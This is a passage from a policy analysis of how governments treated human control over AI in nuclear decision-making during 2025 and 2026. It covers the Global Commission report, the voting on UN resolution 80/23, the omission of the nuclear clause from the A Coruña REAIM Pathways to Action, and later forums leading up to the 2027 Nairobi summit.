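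GC REAIM published its main report, *Responsible by Design*, on 24 September 2025. Three weeks later, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, quoted its nuclear recommendation at a launch event in New York. The commissioners want states to adopt a legally binding instrument that keeps "the decision to authorize the use of nuclear weapons" in human hands (Nakamitsu, 2025, *Remarks at Launch of the First Report of the Global Commission*). They had been warier of treaties earlier in the year, when their submission described binding regimes as "challenging for general purpose technologies". The Dutch government set up the commission, but the recommendation is the commissioners' own and not Dutch policy.

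A treaty would be stronger than the non-binding Seoul paragraph because each member would have a legal duty to leave the decision to humans, and the others could accuse it of breaking the law if it did not. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. The treaty banning nuclear weapons has the same problem. It had 74 members by October 2025, and none of them were nuclear-armed.

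The proposed rule is also narrower than the Seoul clause. It covers only authorisation, so it has the same gap as the Lima statement. A president who ordered retaliation because of a false software warning would comply with the treaty but would probably not meet the Seoul standard.

A narrow rule is easier to turn into law. Whether a person authorised a strike is close to a yes-or-no question, whereas governments have never agreed on what counts as "involvement" or which actions are "critical". Governments are also more likely to accept a legal duty that matches what they already say, and in Lima the United States and China had both affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two standards could work together, with a treaty setting a legal minimum for authorisation and the Seoul clause covering the steps that inform and carry out the decision.

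Nakamitsu also said that the report's red lines include preventing the integration of AI into nuclear decision-making. Taken literally, this goes well beyond the Seoul Blueprint, whose supporters asked for human control but did not ask governments to keep AI out of these decisions.

In response to the report, Nakamitsu took "particular note" of the proposed instrument but did not expressly endorse a new treaty. She repeated the Secretary-General's position that humans must control nuclear weapons for as long as the weapons exist, and urged states to raise the issue in every available forum, including the General Assembly and the review process of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

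Michael Horowitz, a commissioner and the director of Perry World House, argued at the same event for a binding instrument on human control of nuclear weapons. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Responsible by Design* (2025) summarises him as also describing the report's recommendations as practical ones that all states should be able to support. A treaty would also supply the formal renunciation of automated launch that Perry World House later found missing, and it would place little burden on a government that never meant to build such a system.

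The two governments that began REAIM did not publicly take up the idea. At the event, South Korean ambassador Si-jin Song called for a gradual approach, in line with the South Korean government's view that binding rules on military AI are premature. The Dutch ambassador pointed to the draft of resolution 80/58, which the two governments had submitted two days earlier.

### Mexico's resolution on nuclear command systems

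Mexico's delegate told the United Nations that in July 2025 Mexico had begun consulting other governments about a nuclear text (*First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). The UN General Assembly record of the draft lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors. All six countries belong to the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

Their sponsorship complicates Depp's account of why the nuclear clause disappeared from the American-led Declaration. If opponents of nuclear weapons avoid wording on human control because it might legitimise the weapons, these six would have been unlikely to write a resolution about it. But their resolution contains far more disarmament language than the Seoul paragraph, including the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" four times in two pages.

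In the first operative paragraph of resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly "demands" that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. "Demands" is much stronger than "stress" or "especially crucial", but the resolution is not legally binding either.

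The scope also differs, since the Seoul clause covers only critical actions and the Assembly's demand covers whole systems. The resolution would apply to a filter that discards radar signals before anyone sees them, whether or not the filter was considered critical. But "oversight" may require less of people than "involvement", since a supervisor can oversee a system without taking part in its work.

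The Assembly specified who should act, which the Blueprint does not do. It urged nuclear-weapon states that had not yet done so to publish policies affirming that their command systems will remain under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also invited them to tell other governments voluntarily how they put those policies into practice, as far as national security allows, and it put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session.

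The closest link to Seoul is in the preamble. After noting the Biden-Xi statement, the Assembly quoted the three-power formula, from "maintain human control" to "sovereign decisions", and attributed it to France and the United Kingdom without mentioning that the United States had also signed the 2022 paper. The reason for the omission is unclear. The drafters had just named the United States alongside China and may have seen no need to name it again, or American diplomats may have preferred their own phrase, a human "in the loop".

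The Assembly's resolution did not mention REAIM or the Blueprint. A reader would conclude that the formula was the policy of two governments, although 61 had endorsed the same words in Seoul. Mexico's complaint about crediting small groups of like-minded countries may explain the omission, since Mexico made it about the REAIM founders' own resolution in the same weeks.

### How the nuclear-armed states voted

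The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states abstained. RSIS reports the reasons that France, the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Pakistan gave. Russia and India explained their positions in the First Committee.

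| State | Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Stated reason for the 2025 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Endorsed | Against | The text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command systems |
| Pakistan | Endorsed | Abstained | The text left out nuclear risks of AI beyond command systems, and differences in how states run those systems and disclose information about them |
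| China | Attended, did not endorse | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear powers' reasons |
| India | Attended, did not endorse | Abstained | The subject needs more discussion, and AI could improve command systems |
| Russia | Not invited | Against | The resolution was premature, and nuclear-armed states should lead the discussion |
| Israel | Attended, did not endorse | Against | No public explanation apparent |
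| North Korea | Did not endorse | Against | No public explanation apparent |

Russia argued that governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so they could interpret any commitment in conflicting ways. This criticism is fair and also applies to the Seoul wording. Switzerland voted for the resolution but was similarly concerned that it did not address what human control means for nuclear weapons specifically. Russia also objected to separating AI in nuclear systems from the wider balance of power between nuclear-armed states.

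India, which had endorsed neither of the first two REAIM texts, told the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that, in its view, humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the Lima statement, this covers only the decision itself.

### Endorsing Seoul but not the resolution

France, the United Kingdom, the United States and Pakistan declined to vote for resolution 80/23, but they did not renounce human control by doing so, since a government can support a principle and still dislike a text that contains it. It is harder to tell whether their stated reasons would also have been grounds for rejecting the Seoul paragraph.

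The three Western powers complained that the resolution neglected the benefits of AI for nuclear command. That complaint largely applies to the Seoul paragraph too, since it does not mention those benefits either. Their best reply is that the Seoul paragraph has no list of dangers to balance. The resolution has two long preambular passages on dangers, including hallucinations (false outputs that a system presents as fact) and less time to respond, while its only passage on opportunities is about disarmament.

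Other governments made the same complaint but did not vote against the text. Australia and Switzerland wanted more on how AI could reduce nuclear risks, but both voted in favour. Japan, which had endorsed the Blueprint, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. The lack of attention to AI's benefits may explain why the three powers were dissatisfied, but it does not fully explain why they voted against.

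According to RSIS's more convincing explanation, the nuclear powers wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. The three powers had already published policies on human control, so the call to publish one required little of them. Explaining to other governments how they carry out those policies would have been new. The Blueprint did not call for such explanations, and its nuclear clause used wording that the three had written themselves.

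On this reading, the three powers' positions are consistent. They accept human control as a description of their own policy but resist it when states without nuclear weapons demand it, which makes the Seoul text less valuable as a commitment. They could reply that those states do not understand the systems well enough to set rules for them, but the resolution let each nuclear power decide how to apply the principle.

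The United States opposed both 2025 resolutions, including the follow-up to one it had sponsored a year earlier, so it might have rejected almost any UN text on military AI. Britain and France neither opposed resolution 80/58 nor abstained on it, so their votes against 80/23 are better evidence of an objection to its nuclear content than the American vote is.

Pakistan's first reason fits its record well, because it had wanted limits on AI that targets nuclear command systems or could start a pre-emptive strike, and neither the Seoul paragraph nor the resolution provides them. But Pakistan abstained on a resolution that made much the same request as its own submission to the UN earlier that year, which had urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse human control over decisions on nuclear use.

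## The A Coruña summit drops the nuclear language, February to December 2026

The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its outcome document, the Pathways to Action, is longer and more practical than the Blueprint, but it mentions neither nuclear weapons nor weapons of mass destruction. Thirty-five states endorsed it at the close, compared with 61 for the Blueprint in Seoul. No supporter of the Seoul paragraph seems to have renounced it since. During 2026, governments raised human control of nuclear weapons in several other forums.

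### The summit and its endorsers

The organisers had planned the summit for the second half of 2025. RSIS observed that by the time the summit met, governments had lost some momentum on military AI and US-European relations had worsened, partly over Greenland. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published in the week of the summit, predicted little engagement from the United States, which had been active in the first two summits under President Biden.

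Eighty-five states attended the A Coruña summit. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported for Reuters that 35 of them signed the joint declaration on the final day. Waldersee described this as "around a third", but it is 41%. In Seoul, 61 of 96 states, or about 64%, endorsed the Blueprint.

The A Coruña document gained endorsers slowly. RSIS counted 40 on 26 February, and *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026) gave 45 in early July. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's list also has 45. Even with ten late additions, the total is about a quarter below Seoul's.

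France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, three of the four nuclear-armed states that accepted the Seoul clause, also endorsed the A Coruña text, which omits the clause. The fourth, the United States, is not on the list of endorsers, and neither are China, India, Israel, Russia and North Korea. RSIS noted that this was the first REAIM document with neither American nor Chinese support.

About two-thirds of the 45 are European. All five governments that hosted the Seoul summit endorsed the new text, but only four African states did: Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal.

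Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which border Russia and depend heavily on American protection, are not on the list. Their absence would fit the delegates' account, but none of the four seems to have publicly explained it.

Afina, who advised on the process, gave Reuters another explanation: some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrain themselves while their adversaries go ahead. The dilemma is probably stronger for rules on testing and legal review, which take time and money, than for a sentence on nuclear weapons that only restates a government's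 policy.

### Why the United States stayed out

The American government does not appear to have explained its decision, so most accounts infer the reasons from its wider policy. Just Security pointed to the AI strategy that the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, issued on 9 January 2026. The strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and sets no limit on military AI beyond "any lawful use". Just Security also noted that the American delegation had opposed the 2025 UN resolution on military AI partly because it thought settling the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

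An administration that dislikes international rules on AI had little reason to endorse a text full of detailed recommendations, even though REAIM is not a UN body and the same delegation had welcomed talks on military AI outside the UN.

None of these reasons concerns nuclear weapons. The Trump administration has kept the policy of having a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, so its absence from the 2026 list is poor evidence that it has changed its position on the Seoul clause.

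China does not seem to have explained its decision either, though Chinese experts did travel to A Coruña. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, met a group there from CISS, the Tsinghua University centre that had also taken part in Seoul, and discussed the centre's unofficial dialogue with American experts (UNIDIR, 2026).

### From principles to procedures

The Pathways to Action, as REAIM issued it, has seven general paragraphs followed by 21 recommendations, which are much more specific than the Blueprint. Under them, armed forces should keep audit trails, define the tasks for which they have tested each system, and train operators before it enters service. Governments should consider appointing an official such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". The recommendations also use firmer verbs, such as "ensure", "conduct" and "maintain", although the supporters only "invite" governments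 and others to carry them out.

| | Blueprint, Seoul 2024 | Pathways to Action, A Coruña 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 paragraphs | 28 paragraphs |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement for all critical actions | Not mentioned |
| Weapons of mass destruction in general | AI should not help states or terrorist groups acquire them | Not mentioned |
| The human role in military AI | "Appropriate human involvement", with measures on human judgement and control over the use of force | AI should support human judgement and not replace it, with "appropriate" human involvement |
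| American-led Political Declaration | Acknowledged | Not mentioned |
| Endorsers at the close | 61 of 96 attending states | 35 of 85 attending states |
| Nuclear-armed endorsers | France, Pakistan, United Kingdom, United States | France, Pakistan, United Kingdom |

The A Coruña text omits everything in paragraph 5 of the Blueprint, including the parts on disarmament and on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Few governments could have objected to the part about terrorists. The new text does mention terrorist groups, but as people who might tamper with military data.

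The text also drops the phrase "human control". The word "control" occurs only twice, in "loss of control" and "command and control". The text still refers to human judgement, involvement and responsibility, so it keeps the idea that people should be in charge, but it omits the term that had caused the most argument in other talks on both conventional and nuclear weapons.

In paragraph 11, the supporters warn that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it, and mention artificial general intelligence and "even Artificial Superintelligence", meaning systems that match or far exceed human abilities. Since the document covers dangers this large and distant, it could also have included a sentence on nuclear weapons.

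### The nearest surviving passages

Paragraph 12 comes closest to the dropped nuclear clause. It states that decision-support systems, which analyse information for commanders or recommend actions, should "support, not replace" human judgement. The paragraph does not exclude nuclear forces. A program that assesses missile warnings or ranks a president's options is a decision-support system, so the paragraph applies to much of the work covered by the word "informing" in the Seoul clause.

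Paragraph 12 asks for less than the Seoul clause, however. The degree of human involvement should be "appropriate" to factors including the operational context, the system's abilities, the training and fatigue of its users, and the risks and benefits. Suppose a general wants software to pass missile warnings directly to the head of state because an attack could arrive within four minutes. The general could cite the lack of time as part of the operational context, and an opponent could answer that no risk is greater than an accidental nuclear war. Paragraph 12 doesn't settle which of them is right. The Seoul clause has no such qualifier, so it would leave less room for argument.

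Paragraph 12 also does not clearly cover carrying out an order. Its first sentence covers only decision support. The second, on human involvement, could apply to other systems if read alone, but a government could argue that it doesn't because it follows so closely on the first.

The new text is better than the Seoul clause in one respect, because several of its recommendations address what people need in order to exercise control, which the Seoul clause omits. Under these recommendations, operators should understand a system's limits, designers should consider how people and machines interact, and armed forces should guard against corrupted data and learn from reported incidents. A government that applied all of this to its early-warning centres would probably have more effective human control than one that had only endorsed the Seoul clause.

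Paragraph 1 lists "miscalculation, bias, loss of control or escalation" among the risks of military AI. The supporters recognise a need for better shared understanding of these risks but do not link them to any type of weapon. "Loss of control" most naturally means that people can no longer direct an AI system, which could happen in a nuclear force or a fleet of supply drones.

Paragraph 23 is about confidence-building measures, voluntary steps rivals take to reassure one another. Governments might consider "crisis-communication arrangements", which could include a hotline for asking whether a strange radar track or a malfunctioning drone was the start of an attack. A hotline could help prevent a nuclear war by letting leaders check their information with the other side, whereas the Seoul clause is about how each side handles information internally.

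The same paragraph invites governments to share their policies and oversight arrangements on military AI, where national security allows. France and the United Kingdom endorsed this two months after voting against resolution 80/23, the Mexican-led UN text on AI in nuclear command systems, which contained a similar invitation for nuclear forces. They seem to accept voluntary disclosure when they can choose the subject, so their objection to the resolution was not to voluntary disclosure in general.

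### Whether the clause survives by reference

In paragraph 7, the supporters of the new text describe it as "building on" the Call to Action and the Blueprint, and say it is time to put "the principles reflected in these documents" into practice. They make no exception for the nuclear paragraph. In paragraph 26, they also undertake to raise awareness of all three documents in their own industries. If this is taken literally, a British official briefing a company on missile-warning software should also tell it about the nuclear paragraph.

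This wording only weakly preserves the nuclear clause. Diplomats usually "reaffirm" a commitment they want to renew, and "building on" a document is looser. A government could also argue that the nuclear clause is not one of the "principles", because the Blueprint's practical principles are in its second part and the clause is in its first. The supporters promise to put the principles into practice but then recommend nothing specific to nuclear forces.

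A state that endorsed both texts already supports the clause, so the reference adds little. For a state that endorsed only the Pathways to Action, the reference is too indirect to count as acceptance of the clause. The number of such states is unknown because South Korea has not published its list of Seoul endorsers.

No government appears to have repudiated the Seoul clause, either by withdrawing its endorsement or by announcing a contrary policy. The Pathways to Action omits the clause but does not replace or cancel the Blueprint. The two are separate political statements, and a state can support the Blueprint without endorsing the Pathways, as the United States apparently still does.

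The omission still weakens the clause, because the influence of a non-binding text depends largely on governments repeating it and expecting one another to follow it. Anyone who wants to play down the clause can now point out that REAIM included it at only one summit out of three. The wording had also dropped out of the American-led Political Declaration in November 2023, but American officials said publicly then that the subject needed more discussion. Nobody seems to have given a public explanation for the 2026 omission.

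### Possible reasons for the omission

No draft of the Pathways to Action seems to be public, and Spanish officials do not appear to have said why it has no nuclear language. That leaves the text, the timing and the list of endorsers as evidence.

RSIS found the omission unsurprising, arguing that governments with nuclear weapons do not want others to limit what they do with them. It cited the vote on resolution 80/23, which no nuclear-armed state supported. This explanation for the missing clause is hard to accept, since four of those states endorsed the clause in 2024 and three of the four had written it. They had not treated it as a limit that others were imposing on their arsenals.

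The RSIS argument is stronger when applied to the proposal its analysts were discussing. They were comparing the new text with the recommendations of the Global Commission, which had called for a legally binding agreement on human control over authorising nuclear use. Nuclear-armed governments could well resist a treaty but accept a political statement in their own words. The drafters certainly knew of the recommendation. Five commissioners presented the report in plenary, according to HCSS (2026), the Hague think tank that serves as the commission's secretariat. In paragraph 4, the supporters "take note" of the report and its recommendations, a phrase that in diplomatic usage implies neither approval nor disapproval.

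Of the possible reasons for dropping the nuclear language, the shift to practical implementation has the most direct evidence. Just Security reported before the summit that the organisers thought the Blueprint had too little on how to carry out its principles and planned to devote the new document to that. HCSS and UNIDIR also described implementation as the summit's main task. The day before the summit opened, HCSS and a Canadian partner held a workshop on a management chart that shows who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed at each stage of a system's life. A document focused on implementation would naturally cover procurement and training more than weapons of mass destruction.

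This also explains why the drafters dropped all of paragraph 5 and not only its contested last clause, but not why they left out even a single sentence on the subject. Practical advice on nuclear command would have been difficult to write, because governments keep the systems secret and most REAIM participants know little about them. But the drafters could have repeated the Seoul wording without that knowledge.

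The organisers may have hoped to keep American support. The absence of "human control" is some evidence for this, since American diplomats have long resisted the term for conventional weapons. But dropping the nuclear clause would have been an odd concession, because it was American language and matched a policy that the Trump administration had kept. The administration objected to international rule-making on AI in general, and a document with 21 recommendations did not address that objection.

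China is a more plausible target. Just Security wrote that the nuclear language was the "main reason" for China's objection in 2024. It gave no source, and the Chinese government has not confirmed the claim, but the organisers may have believed it too. The new text also drops the reference to "irresponsible actors" and the acknowledgement of the Political Declaration, both of which could have bothered China, and gives more prominence to the UN, China's preferred forum. If the drafters were trying to win China back, they removed nearly every known or suspected obstacle without success. They could equally have made the same changes to keep the text generally uncontroversial.

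The last possibility, that governments left the subject to the UN, seems unlikely. The General Assembly had adopted a resolution on nuclear matters, 80/23, nine weeks earlier, and drafters who wanted to direct readers to the UN would surely have mentioned it. But the supporters' list of recent developments in paragraph 3 names the two resolutions on military AI in general and omits 80/23, which the Assembly adopted on the same day as one of them.

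That gap suggests the resolution may instead have made a nuclear sentence harder to agree on in A Coruña. The states that later endorsed the Pathways to Action had split over the resolution. Austria and Malta had sponsored it, Australia and Switzerland had voted for it, Japan and Pakistan had abstained, and France and the United Kingdom had voted against. Any nuclear sentence might have reopened the dispute, with one side asking for the UN wording and the other for Seoul's. The drafters in 2024 didn't have to choose between wordings, because the three-power formula had no serious rival.

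The most likely explanation is that the organisers wanted a practical document focused on implementation and had little reason to add a subject on which their own supporters had just disagreed in public. This is an inference, but it accounts for two facts that the other explanations leave unexplained: the loss of the harmless parts of paragraph 5 and the lack of any mention of resolution 80/23.

### Nuclear decisions in other forums during 2026

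The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the first chance to return to the subject. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), a collection of reference documents, reprinted the Assembly's demand for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. But the conference ended without a consensus document, so the treaty's members adopted no common wording on AI.

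From 15 to 17 June, governments and civil society groups met in Geneva for the informal exchange that resolution 80/58 had set up. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first UN meeting on military AI as a whole. The United States did not attend. Most of the discussion was about conventional war. Participants heard, for example, about the Maven Smart System, software that had helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year.

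Some participants warned that AI in nuclear command and control could cause escalation, and many insisted that humans, not machines, must make decisions on using nuclear weapons. That position, like the Lima statement, is narrower than the Seoul clause. Klare reported no consensus on what to do about military AI in general. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, and Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested using the following months to prepare next steps for the General Assembly.

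In July a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome against the reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) took up the appeal in September and criticised the nuclear powers for holding no sustained talks on how each would put human control into practice. It proposed that they begin with a formal commitment and then discuss "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would stop an AI system from taking steps towards nuclear use. Firebreaks would be more concrete than anything in the Seoul paragraph, and engineers could test them, but a rival government would still find them hard to inspect.

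UNIDIR opened a new forum on military AI on 22 October, as part of a centre on AI, peace and security that the institute had set up over the summer. Two days earlier, the institute's director, Robin Geiss, said that "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow, including in the nuclear domain", according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Geiss added that AI was entering so many areas, including early warning, that it was difficult to tell at what point people were really losing control. The Seoul clause leaves much the same difficulty because it does not define which actions are "critical".

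The centre has received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. No REAIM document has had the support of all five, and Russia has endorsed none. Paying for research commits a government to far less than endorsing a text does, and Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. But the forum gives officials and experts from all five countries a place to discuss the subject without first agreeing on wording.

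The First Committee of the General Assembly took up disarmament again in October and November. Resolution 80/23 had put AI in nuclear command on the Assembly's agenda, and Mexico was still campaigning on the issue. On 3 November its foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said Mexico was promoting an international initiative to keep AI from deciding whether to use weapons of mass destruction (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). That term covers chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones.

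The results of the committee's 2026 votes on the two AI subjects do not seem to have been widely reported, so the 2025 votes are the latest firm measure of support. A second nuclear resolution would be most informative if France, Britain or Pakistan changed its vote.

In November, separate UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons ended in an agreement to keep talking. Opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened the text, and governments left open whether any future rules would be legally binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Just Security had predicted that such an outcome would bring loud calls for a treaty through the General Assembly, and that states would then be unlikely to accept another formal UN process on military AI in general. If that prediction holds, REAIM may remain the main forum for military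 AI in general, though perhaps with less attention from governments.

On 4 December, at the end of a conference in New York, the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons made the year's clearest statement on those weapons, calling for human control over them because of the risks of AI. The nuclear powers did not attend, according to Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). As with resolution 80/23, opponents of nuclear weapons were willing to use the language of human control in a text of their own.

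### The fourth summit

The A Coruña summit ended without a host for the next one, and Geiss told delegates that REAIM was at "an inflection point". On 19 June 2026 Kenya announced that it would host the fourth summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. Kenya's special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, made the announcement at a conference in Geneva, according to Kenya News Agency's *Kenya secures hosting rights for global military AI summit*. The Nairobi summit will be the first REAIM summit in Africa.

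Kenya co-hosted the Seoul summit and organised the African consultations in 2024 and 2025, so its officials know the Blueprint well. Their plans so far resemble those for A Coruña. Thigo said the 2027 summit would focus on practical implementation, including training, institutions and cooperation between governments and industry (CIO Africa's *Kenya To Host Global Military AI Summit In 2027*).

It is uncertain whether Nairobi will produce another document for states to endorse. Harjani advises against making one the main goal and prefers working groups on specific problems, a permanent forum with companies, and more regional training. The idea of working groups comes from the American-led Political Declaration. Its supporters formed three in November 2024, on assurance, accountability and oversight, before the new American administration paused the work.

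Without an outcome document, there would be no REAIM text in which to restore the nuclear clause. A working group could examine human control in nuclear warning systems, and Britain, France and Pakistan could contribute experience that the other endorsers lack. Harjani's examples of suitable topics are military decision-making, international law and the testing of AI systems, and do not include nuclear weapons. If Kenya drafts a document, it could copy the clause from the Blueprint, but it would have to persuade both the states that want the stronger UN wording and those that voted against that wording.
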